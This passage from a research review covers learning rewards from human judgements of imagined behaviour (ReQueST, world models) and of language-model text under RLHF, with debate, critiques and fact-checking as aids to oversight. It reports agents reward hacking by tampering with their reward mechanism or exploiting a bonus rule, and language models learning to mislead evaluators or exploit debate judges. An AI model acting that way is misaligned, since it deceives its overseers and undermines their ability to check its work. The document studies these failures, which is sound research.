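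The learner can also use the formula to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information and prove that the learner should stop once the penalty for every remaining question exceeds its expected information. The penalty might reflect how long an answer takes or how hard the two options are to compare. In one version, the penalty is smaller if the two options differ mainly in one feature, such as speed, than if they differ in several.

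### Testing the easier questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people judge simulated driving and a robot tossing objects into baskets. Another 12 judged a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

On all three tasks, participants found the questions chosen for information gain significantly easier than those chosen by volume removal. Volume removal also produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart, significantly more than information gain did for driving and tossing. On these two tasks, participants then compared the behaviour each method had learned from their answers, and significantly preferred what was learned from the easier questions.

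These results show that allowing for people's uncertainty can make questions easier and teach the learner more. However, participants first ranked the features by importance, to help them answer consistently. Someone who hadn't yet decided whether speed mattered more than distance might have found both sets of questions harder.

The researchers also tested an "about equal" option, but only with simulated users. In their model, the chance of choosing it depends on the smallest difference a person can notice. With the setting they used, a simulated user would choose it 46% of the time if the two rewards were the same, and 10% of the time if they differed by three points. The option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning for both methods. In most of the tasks, the "about equal" answers themselves also helped, since the learner could use them as evidence that the two rewards were close.

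The simulated users had an advantage over real ones, because their choices of "about equal" followed the learner's own model of how people answer. Real people may be less predictable. They may also choose "about equal" because they can't work out what a video shows, rather than because they think the two drives are equally good.

The information formula has the same limitation. Its second term accounts for people who hesitate between two similar rewards, but not for people who can't make sense of the clips, so a learner could predict a confident answer to a comparison that nobody understands.

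### Making simulated driving look like driving

An imagined drive can obey the laws of physics and still be something no driver would do. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) warns that maximising information does not directly favour realistic trajectories. Its solution is to sample several possible reward functions and show people the best drive under each. These drives should look purposeful, because each one does well on some reward function.

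*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) had already used a similar method for driving. The researchers prepared 7,000 questions from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible reward functions. They rejected reward functions that would, for example, encourage crashes.

This makes the questions easier to understand, but it loses some of the benefit of imagined behaviour. If every driver in the videos is trying to drive sensibly, people have few chances to condemn dangerous driving, so the learner may have to guess how bad a crash would be.

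### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method that looks for dangerous behaviour. It doesn't need an existing simulator because it learns one from recordings.

1. The learner records what happens when an agent acts at random, then trains a model to predict how each action changes the situation. This is the dynamics model. For images, it also trains an encoder and decoder so that it can work with short codes, as image generators do.
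2. It constructs trajectories and asks a person to label every step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. It trains several neural networks on these labels. Their average prediction becomes the reward model, with a fixed number of points for each label.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
5. The agent uses the dynamics model to predict where different actions would lead and chooses those with the highest predicted reward.

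In a car-racing game, a good step earns 10 points, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −1. If the reward model gives a step a 70% chance of being good, 20% of being neutral and 10% of being unsafe, the predicted reward is 6.9 points.

The learner constructs queries with four acquisition functions, which look for different kinds of trajectory:

- **The greatest uncertainty.** The learner looks for behaviour on which its reward networks disagree. In the racing game, the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down.
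- **The highest predicted reward.** If the person says that this behaviour isn't good, the learner has found a mistake that an agent could exploit. Exploiting such mistakes is called reward hacking.
- **The lowest predicted reward.** This produces examples of danger, such as the car leaving the road as quickly as possible.
- **The greatest novelty.** The learner looks for trajectories unlike those it already has labels for. The recordings mostly showed a moving car, so it constructed one that stood still.

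To keep the trajectories realistic, the learner maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where τ is the trajectory, J is one of the four acquisition functions and p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is according to the model trained on recordings. The number λ sets how much realism counts. At λ = 0, only the acquisition function counts, while a high λ penalises trajectories that the model considers unlikely.

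### What ReQueST learned from simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a navigation task and the racing game. Programs that simulated users supplied all the labels.

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner of a square, far from the trap, so agents trained on real movements never learned about it. ReQueST could request a label for any position. After a few examples, its reward model wrongly predicted that moving further up and right, past the goal, would bring more reward. ReQueST therefore constructed positions in the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. These labels corrected the mistake before the agent could act on it.

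The agent then started the test in the upper right corner, close to the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on real movements failed 75% of the time. Across the three tasks, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of these alternatives.

Much of this advantage came from differences between training and testing. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation learners under their training conditions, ReQueST did no better than learning from real examples, and sometimes did worse. Imagined behaviour is most useful when an agent will face situations that its recordings rarely include.

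### More realistic or more informative?

The three tasks called for different amounts of realism.

| Task | Difference between training and testing | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Real training examples showed 5 to 9, test images 0 to 4 | An intermediate value of λ |
| Navigation | The agent started in opposite corners | λ = 0 |
| Car racing | None | Only trajectories that the dynamics model predicted |

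For navigation, Reddy and colleagues tested only the two extreme values of λ, and they had designed the task so that λ = 0 should perform best. A position inside the trap was unrealistic only because the agent couldn't have reached it in one step, and a person could still see that it was in the trap. People may therefore be able to label a single situation without believing the route that led to it.

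In the racing game, by contrast, the strictest setting worked best. Under that setting, the learner could choose the actions, but the dynamics model determined everything that followed. The learner did not have to prepare for a change of conditions, so strange images helped less.

These results show how realism affected learning when programs gave the answers. The program that labelled digits was a classifier trained on all the labelled data, and it could label even a meaningless image as a digit. People would probably do better with more realistic images than the digit experiment suggests, because they would sometimes be unable to label unrealistic ones reliably.

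In the racing game, the learner constructed incomprehensible trajectories even with a high λ, which heavily penalises unlikely ones. The researchers also had to start each trajectory from a real image and restrict how far the search could depart from the dynamics model's predictions. These restrictions made it harder for the search to leave the range of plausible images, much as the generators that replaced pixel averages did for image queries.

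### Paid annotators in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with people. Their agent saw a simulated 3D arena in first person and had to eat three apples by walking up to them. The third apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

In the other version, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward an ordinary agent would receive. An agent could raise its reward without eating anything by pushing the blocks apart. Touching the blocks counted as unsafe, so this version tested whether an agent would learn to leave its own reward mechanism alone.

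Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, trying to avoid danger. The researchers used the recordings to train a dynamics model that predicted video. One contractor then spent eight hours judging 500 clips of random imagined behaviour. After the first reward model was ready, the learner constructed another 200 clips predicted to be very good or very bad, and judging these took two hours. People therefore spent 160 hours providing recordings and only ten judging imagined behaviour.

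The contractors drew a curve under the video showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of labelling each step. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its lowest value near danger. When Rahtz and colleagues used the original three labels instead, the agent barely managed one apple, partly because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. With a curve, the contractors could give credit for getting closer, so the learner learned something even from unsuccessful attempts.

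In the arena with edges, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer accidents during training than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell off more than 900 times even in the best case. ReQueST's only training accidents were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. After training, its agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three and an agent that moved at random ate one.

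In the arena with blocks, the standard agent pushed them apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task, although it sometimes touched the blocks. This is good evidence that people's judgements of imagined behaviour can teach an agent to avoid real danger. But all the danger was easy to recognise, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't detect.

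### When the video falls apart

The learned simulator's videos were small, at 96 by 72 pixels, and not always clear. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues report that the poor image quality affected both the agent and the quality of people's feedback. The contractors already found it hard to judge distances to apples consistently, and blurred images made it harder.

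The contractors could not abstain. If they couldn't tell what was happening, their instructions were to draw the curve at zero, which was also the correct score for looking at an empty wall. The learner therefore treated an unclear view as one where nothing good or bad was happening. If a blur hid the edge of the arena, the reward model could learn that this dangerous view was harmless.

This matters even more because the agent uses the same simulator to plan. It may prefer a blurred prediction of danger to a clear one, because the reward model scores the blurred one as neutral. Rahtz and colleagues do not list this among the failures they observed. Marking blurred frames as unreadable and leaving them out of training would reduce the risk.

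Another failure involved the reward. The contractors' curves rewarded the agent for being near an apple but not for eating it, so the researchers added a bonus whenever the predicted reward rose high and then fell suddenly. The fall was supposed to mean that the apple had disappeared because the agent had eaten it. Sometimes the agent approached an apple, turned away sharply and collected the bonus without eating anything. It was exploiting a flaw in the rule that the researchers had added to people's judgements of imagined behaviour.

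### Letting a person do the imagining

A person can also choose which imagined behaviour to judge. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person play the racing game inside a learned simulator, often called a world model. The player deliberately drove well at some times and badly at others. The program then cut these drives into short clips for a person to compare.

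The player completed ten imagined drives in about five minutes. In the same study, ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each clip, so a person would have waited about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model. When both methods used the same kind of label, playing also led to better driving, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). The player's clips were more varied than ReQueST's.

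The drawback is that a player may not think of the situations in which the reward model is wrong. ReQueST searches for those mistakes, and its clips covered a few regions that the player's didn't. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations of little importance. But rare situations can matter a great deal for safety, so their suggestion to start with a player's drives and add a few constructed queries seems sensible.

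They also tested an option to call two clips equal. It made no significant difference to how well the car drove or how often it went onto the grass, and it barely changed the time each answer took. This is less encouraging than the results for Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users. But one person gave most of the answers and each finished model had only ten test drives, so this experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

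Asking about safety separately helped more. The annotator first said whether each clip was safe, and compared their quality only if both were safe. The learner gave full weight to a preference for a safe clip over an unsafe one, and less weight to a preference between two safe clips. The trained car spent significantly less time on the grass. It also drove more cautiously and earned fewer points than a car trained on comparisons that allowed ties. If both clips were unsafe, the learner recorded a tie, even if one car had only touched the grass and the other had driven across it.

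Wrong answers about unsafe clips harmed performance most. When Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the version with safety questions still drove fairly well. When they corrupted answers about pairs with at least one unsafe clip, it was somewhat robust to error rates of up to 10% but failed above 15%. A learner that looks for unsafe behaviour should therefore make that behaviour as easy to recognise as possible, even if its questions become less informative.

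The study also gives reason to doubt tests with simulated users. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that a program can't give realistic feedback by applying the real game's reward function to imagined drives, because that function wasn't defined for them. A person has to interpret what the images show. For the same reason, Baum and Lang had to invent an oracle for points between real examples.

### Judging a world that may be wrong

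People can judge imagined behaviour even when the images are imperfect. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained one world model on only 25 recorded drives instead of 600. It could barely reproduce bends in the road, but people's feedback still taught the car to stay off the grass. The loss of performance was limited when the annotator also answered the safety questions. With ten recorded drives, the car could hardly drive at all. Telling road from grass requires less detail than judging the distance to an apple, which may explain why poor images did less harm here than in the 3D arena.

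A convincing video can also mislead people if it gets the physics wrong. Suppose it shows a car taking a sharp bend at full speed without skidding. A person may reasonably approve of the drive in the video, even though a real car would skid. An agent that plans with the same world model will expect the manoeuvre to work and may try it on a real road.

Researchers have begun to check imagined physics automatically. *WorldPhy* (2026) introduces a reward model that scores the physical plausibility of robot videos made by world models. To test whether its scores matched human preferences, the researchers had people compare 50 pairs of videos, each pair showing the same task from the same starting image. People could also express no preference. The model's scores matched their choices more accurately than those of the other reward models tested. The researchers also collected 50 pairs made by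 other world models to test whether the scores generalised. Samples of this size can detect large differences, but an accuracy of 80% on 50 pairs would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

People's preferences can also help to correct a world model. In *RENEW* (2026), the learner uses labels that mark which of two predictions of what will happen next is better. A simple world model trained from scratch this way needed about a million labels to match what it could learn from 1,000 real transitions. Improving an existing world model took only 1,600 labels. At seven seconds per comparison, as in the racing study, a million labels would take a person nearly 2,000 hours, and 1,600 would take about three.

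Even that estimate assumes that people know which prediction is right. In the experiment that started from scratch, a program chose whichever prediction was closer to the real outcome. People could easily reject a prediction in which a car vanished, but to choose between two videos of the same car skidding slightly different distances, they would have to know how far it would really skid.

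## What if people can read a system's output but cannot tell whether it is right?

Someone who compares two videos of a skidding car can see both clearly and still not know which skid is realistic. Text from language models causes this difficulty much more often, because a false sentence in good English looks just like a true one, whereas an image that blends a 5 and a 7 looks wrong at a glance. Even so, developers use people's judgements of such text to train the models that write it.

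### A model that writes its own questions

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies reward learning to a language model that has already learnt to write by predicting text and imitating good answers:

1. Give the model a prompt, such as a user's question, and have it write two answers.
2. Ask a person which answer is better.
3. Fit a reward model to many such choices. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that people prefer the first, by the formula Yu and Grauman used for ranking shoes. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.
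4. Train the language model to write answers with high predicted scores.
5. In online versions of the method, have the improved model write new answers and return to the second step.

A model writes the pairs of answers that people compare, so each comparison resembles a synthesised query. Each round of training also changes the answers people will see in the next one. But the prompts usually come from an existing collection, so the learner constructs only part of the query.

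Reddy and colleagues used the term "query synthesis" for ReQueST, in which an optimiser constructs each trajectory. Language-model researchers tend to describe the task differently. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) calls its method response sampling, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls its method active learning. Treating feedback training as query synthesis is therefore an analogy, and it is imperfect in two ways.

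First, the model normally samples its answers, picking each word at random according to the probabilities it has learnt. It doesn't search for the pair of answers whose comparison would teach it most, whereas Lang and Baum's algorithm placed every image where a person's label would help locate a boundary. Second, people compare the quality of two answers instead of naming a class. They don't have to decide how good an answer must be, but their choice doesn't show whether the better answer is correct, since both may be wrong.

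### Why the text stays readable

Sampling from a language model keeps queries readable, much as sampling from a good image generator does, because nearly all of the model's probability goes to text that reads like real writing. Training for reward could undo this, because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have judged. Gibberish might get a high score by accident, and the language model would then learn to produce it.

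Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Feng and colleagues write the goal as maximising

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the predicted reward, π the current model and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the current model writes. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how much drift costs.

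Suppose the current model has learnt to write a string of gibberish one time in ten, while the starting model would write it with probability e^(−300). The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is about 298. With β at 0.1, the value Feng and colleagues used, the penalty reduces the reward by about 30 points each time the model writes the string.

The penalty is equivalent to two bonuses. The first is β times the average log-probability of the answers under the starting model, which rewards realism as ReQueST's λ log p(τ) does. The second is β times the entropy of the current model's answers, which rewards variety and should reduce the near-copies that Zhu and Bento suspected in their generated digits.

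However, the penalty does little to keep answers correct. Suppose the starting model gives the right date for an event 60% of the time and a wrong date 40% of the time. If training changes these rates to 10% and 90%, the penalty is only 0.055 points. If people find the answer slightly more convincing with the wrong date, the gain in reward could easily exceed that penalty.

### Choosing which answers to compare

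Some methods choose or shape the answers so that the model learns more from people's choices. Feng and colleagues show that two things make a pair informative. The first is the product p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people prefer the first answer. It is highest, at 0.25, when the answers are equally good. If the first answer is three points better, p is about 0.95 and the product is only about 0.045. The second is how differently the two answers depend on the model's parameters, so a pair of identical answers is uninformative even though they tie. The best pairs are close in quality but different in kind, such as a short technical answer and a long friendly one.

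Their method, PILAF, samples two ordinary answers half the time. Otherwise, it samples one answer from a version of the model that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a version that partly reverses it. Suppose training has raised the probability of a word coming next from 30% to 60%. With β at 0.1, the first version gives that word a probability of about 63%, and the second about 57%. These small changes add up over hundreds of words, but each answer is still one the ordinary model might have written.

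In one experiment, PILAF needed about 40% less labelling and computing than ordinary sampling. Its final model had an average reward of −9.80 and a drift of 25.0, for a total of −12.30 after the penalty for drift. Ordinary sampling produced a lower reward (−10.16) and more drift (35.2), for a total of −13.68. A reward model replaced human labellers throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether people could judge the pairs.

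Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also favour near-ties, but their method chooses from existing pairs. Earlier methods often selected the pair with the most uncertain score difference, which Zhao and Jun point out can waste labels. If the learner estimates that one answer is between one and five points better, the winner is already clear. An estimated difference between −0.2 and 0.3 points is more precise but leaves the winner in doubt, so their method selects that pair.

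Melikidze and colleagues ran experiments and reached a different conclusion. For each prompt, their program collected answers from 30 language models, predicted how good each answer was and how uncertain that prediction was, and selected two answers for a judge to compare. The researchers used the comparisons to train a language model directly and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on standard tests, where a perfect score is 1.

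| How the program chose two answers | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair whose winner was most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that were both likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One answer likely to be good and one likely to be bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

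For training the language model, the most uncertain pairs worked worse than random ones, while pairs with a large gap between the two answers worked much better. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of these large-gap pairs gave better results than training on 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a clear difference giving a less noisy signal than a small difference between two strong answers.

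These results suggest that a comparison can be useful without being difficult, though they don't refute Zhao and Jun, who aim to predict the winner of every pair, including the close ones. People would presumably find it easier to choose between a good answer and a bad one than between two good ones, but the experiment can't confirm this because its judge was a large language model. About half of the gain from pairing a good answer with a bad one also came from a test of which answers readers would prefer, not which were correct.

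Other recent methods influence what the model writes. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a bonus that encourages the model to write kinds of answers that earlier comparisons hardly cover. This is closer to query synthesis than ordinary sampling is. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) looks for pairs whose uncertainty matters most for improving the language model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), an algorithm that estimates its own uncertainty and uses it to select pairs needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match conventional training on 200,000. When a learner trains on a tenth as many choices, each wrong choice has correspondingly more influence.

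### What the methods assume about annotators

Under the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a true score and people make random mistakes, mostly when two scores are close. Zhao and Jun also assume that repeating a question produces a new, independent choice, and that no two answers tie exactly. Under these assumptions, a learner can find the better of two answers, however close their scores, by asking often enough. If people choose the better answer 55% of the time, the majority of about 270 choices will be right 95% of the time. But as with image labels, one person's repeated choices are unlikely to be independent, and choices by 270 different people may show only how many prefer, say, brevity to detail.

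Shared mistakes are worse, because the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent them. It defines the better answer as the one that people tend to choose. Suppose that four out of five people prefer a wrong answer because it sounds more authoritative. The formula then scores the wrong answer ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher than the right one. Collecting more choices makes the learner's estimate of this gap more precise.

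Feng and colleagues' simulated annotator fitted these assumptions perfectly because it used the same formula to make its choices. Such an experiment can show that a method learns a given set of preferences efficiently, but not that the preferences are right.

Some researchers also let the learner choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select annotators by their expected expertise, and one that chooses the conversation and the annotator together. This helps only if some annotators know the answer and the learner can identify them.

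### Disagreements and shared errors

Lang and Baum could tell something was wrong because people's answers were inconsistent. Annotators who see an unrecognisable image can also decline to label it. But if everyone who reads a fluent wrong answer confidently makes the same mistake, researchers may see neither of these signs.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives some idea of how often people share errors about text. The researchers asked 475 people, who could research the answers online, to judge whether sentences written by Google's language model, Gemini, were factually accurate. They then compared these ratings with labels from more careful raters for 1,918 sentences. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time.

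If five people are each right 75.1% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote should be wrong about 10% of the time. The actual vote was wrong nearly twice as often, so the mistakes must have tended to fall on the same sentences. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the researchers counted ties as "inaccurate" and the reference labels may contain errors. The study also doesn't show how confident people were when they agreed on a wrong answer. They could say they were unable to assess a sentence confidently, but were asked to avoid this.

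Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge whether programs written by a language model were correct. Their judgements had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program worked, compared with 0.59 with the results of two very simple tests and 0.63 with other evaluators' judgements. The evaluators evidently relied on similar quick checks, which tended to miss the same faults.

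Mistakes can also remain after people have checked the labels. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) used a language model to help recheck 100 labels that described how research papers had obtained their data. The labels had already passed a check by people, but 26% were wrong. Annotators often missed fine details.

But people also disagree openly about text. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four of its authors rated critiques of experiment designs and measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For critiques that pointed out structural errors, agreement was still low after two rounds of practice, then rose to 0.48 in the third round and 0.77 in the fourth. For critiques that pointed out missed opportunities, it reached 0.71 and then 0.85. Practising together made the raters more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because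 they could have learned to make the same mistakes.

Images and text therefore differ only in degree. A misleading photograph can fool nearly everyone, and readers can be openly undecided about an obscure paragraph. Still, readers are less likely to notice the difficulty in a fluent text than in a blurred image, and a learning system that relies on disagreement or abstention to detect errors will miss the ones that readers share.

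### Evaluators before and after feedback training

Training could make shared errors more common, because a model gains reward from any answer that people wrongly approve. Wen and colleagues tested this with two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained for that task and the other on general human preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people check code.

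Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
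| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct after training, but people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. They also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since they spent about as long on each output as before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the trained models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem, rather than training in general.

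In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far these results apply to normal feedback training. They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could only score answers by how plausible they sounded. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

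Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages accounted for most of the gain. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the program had cut off about a third of the prompts, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

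*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the reanalysis, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They write that such shortening is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long source.

The reanalysis shows that the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how much ordinary training increases people's errors. It also shows that the problem arises when the reward model sees an answer without the passage, which puts it in the same position as a person who can read an answer but can't check it. Neither can reward correctness directly, so a model trained on their judgements learns mainly to be convincing. When the reward model could see the passage, being right was the better way to earn reward. Chandna and colleagues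 accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

### Getting help from critiques

A model can help people notice mistakes by pointing them out. *UnexpectedParrots* compared critiques written by people with critiques written by two versions of an AI system, only one of which simulated the proposed experiment first. Raters scored the critiques for importance and validity. The two versions averaged 2.44 and 2.31, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the human critiques averaged 1.53.

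This shows that models can write critiques that experts value, which is a necessary first step, but not that the critiques helped anyone judge more accurately. The raters had also written the paper, and a fluent but mistaken critique could have fooled them as any other fluent text could.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs. It also warns that critics can invent problems, so someone who couldn't judge an answer then has to judge the criticism of it. That may be easier if the criticism is specific, because a reader can test a claim such as "the third line fails if the list is empty". A vague objection is no easier to check than the original answer. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a system that writes critiques, did better than individual people, but that people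 working with it did no better than the system on its own.

### Having two models argue

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope each debater will expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed. They often compare debate with a single adviser arguing for one answer, which may be wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both on people who had no expertise in the topics. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life, and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken general belief about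 the topic. The five experiments involved 507 people in all.

Debate significantly raised the judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% that guessing would produce. The final accuracies differ by only about nine points, which could be due to chance if each group had around 100 people. Anyone relying on these judgements after a debate would still be misled more than four times in ten.

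Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they present as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). The best result came from combining several people's answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But letting judges discuss a case could spread mistakes. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

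The evidence against relying on a single adviser is more consistent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the adviser argued against their initial belief. Among people whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Debate led to higher accuracy and made people's confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

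Debate is likely to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and can quote or demonstrate it. In earlier experiments described by Carro and colleagues, debate beat a single adviser when only the debaters could see the source text, but short debates in which judges had limited access to the text didn't improve accuracy. Debate still depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four supervision methods in which debate did best at a given difference in ability, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues also mention an experiment in which training on debates improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

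### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a reader who finds most of them right may miss the one that is wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore asked people about single sentences and built a model that split each sentence into separate claims. The model searched the web for evidence on each claim, selected quotations, explained whether they supported the claim, and rated the claims and then the whole sentence.

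The model rated every sentence 50 times and took the most common rating as its answer. Its confidence was the share of the 50 ratings that matched this answer. Alone, the model rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for people's majority votes. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these sentences and the model decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

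The researchers then tried ten ways of giving people the model's findings. When people saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations worked better, and raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. People could use good evidence without following the model when its reasoning was wrong. The study supports giving annotators material they can check, though it doesn't separate the benefit of splitting up claims from that of finding evidence.

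As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that suggested an answer made them less accurate. A method that improves new annotators' judgements may therefore need changing or removing later.

Dividing the work also misses mistakes that no single part contains. Every sentence in a medical answer could be true while the answer omits a crucial warning. Somebody still has to judge whether the parts together make a good answer, and that can be as hard as the original question.

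### Using models as judges

Developers can also replace people with a model, which is cheaper and, in Jain and colleagues' study, more accurate on average. But the model's confidence was an imperfect guide to which sentences it got wrong. It made about 236 mistakes on the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 low-confidence sentences sent to people. The model was confident about the other 125, and no person reviewed them, so even perfect human judgments on the 280 would have brought overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

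Repeating the question 50 times doesn't expose persistent errors. Annotators were useful in this study because some of their mistakes differed from the model's. That advantage shrinks if the judge learns from the annotators' choices.

Debate has not given model judges a reliable advantage either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. No method of combining several model judges produced a significant gain. Both models were already far more accurate than the human judges, so debate had fewer errors to correct. Still, the results don't justify assuming that what helps people will also help models.

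A model trained on human choices learns people's mistakes along with their knowledge. Wen and colleagues point out that people with little time often approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that predicts these choices accurately has to give such answers high scores. It can also make new mistakes on text unlike anything that people have judged. Training on the choices of more careful annotators and giving the judge access to evidence both reduce the mistakes learned from people.

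Jain and colleagues also measured their model's accuracy against labels from those annotators, who had taken more care than ordinary raters. If the annotators accepted a false sentence and the model gave it the same rating, that rating counted as correct.
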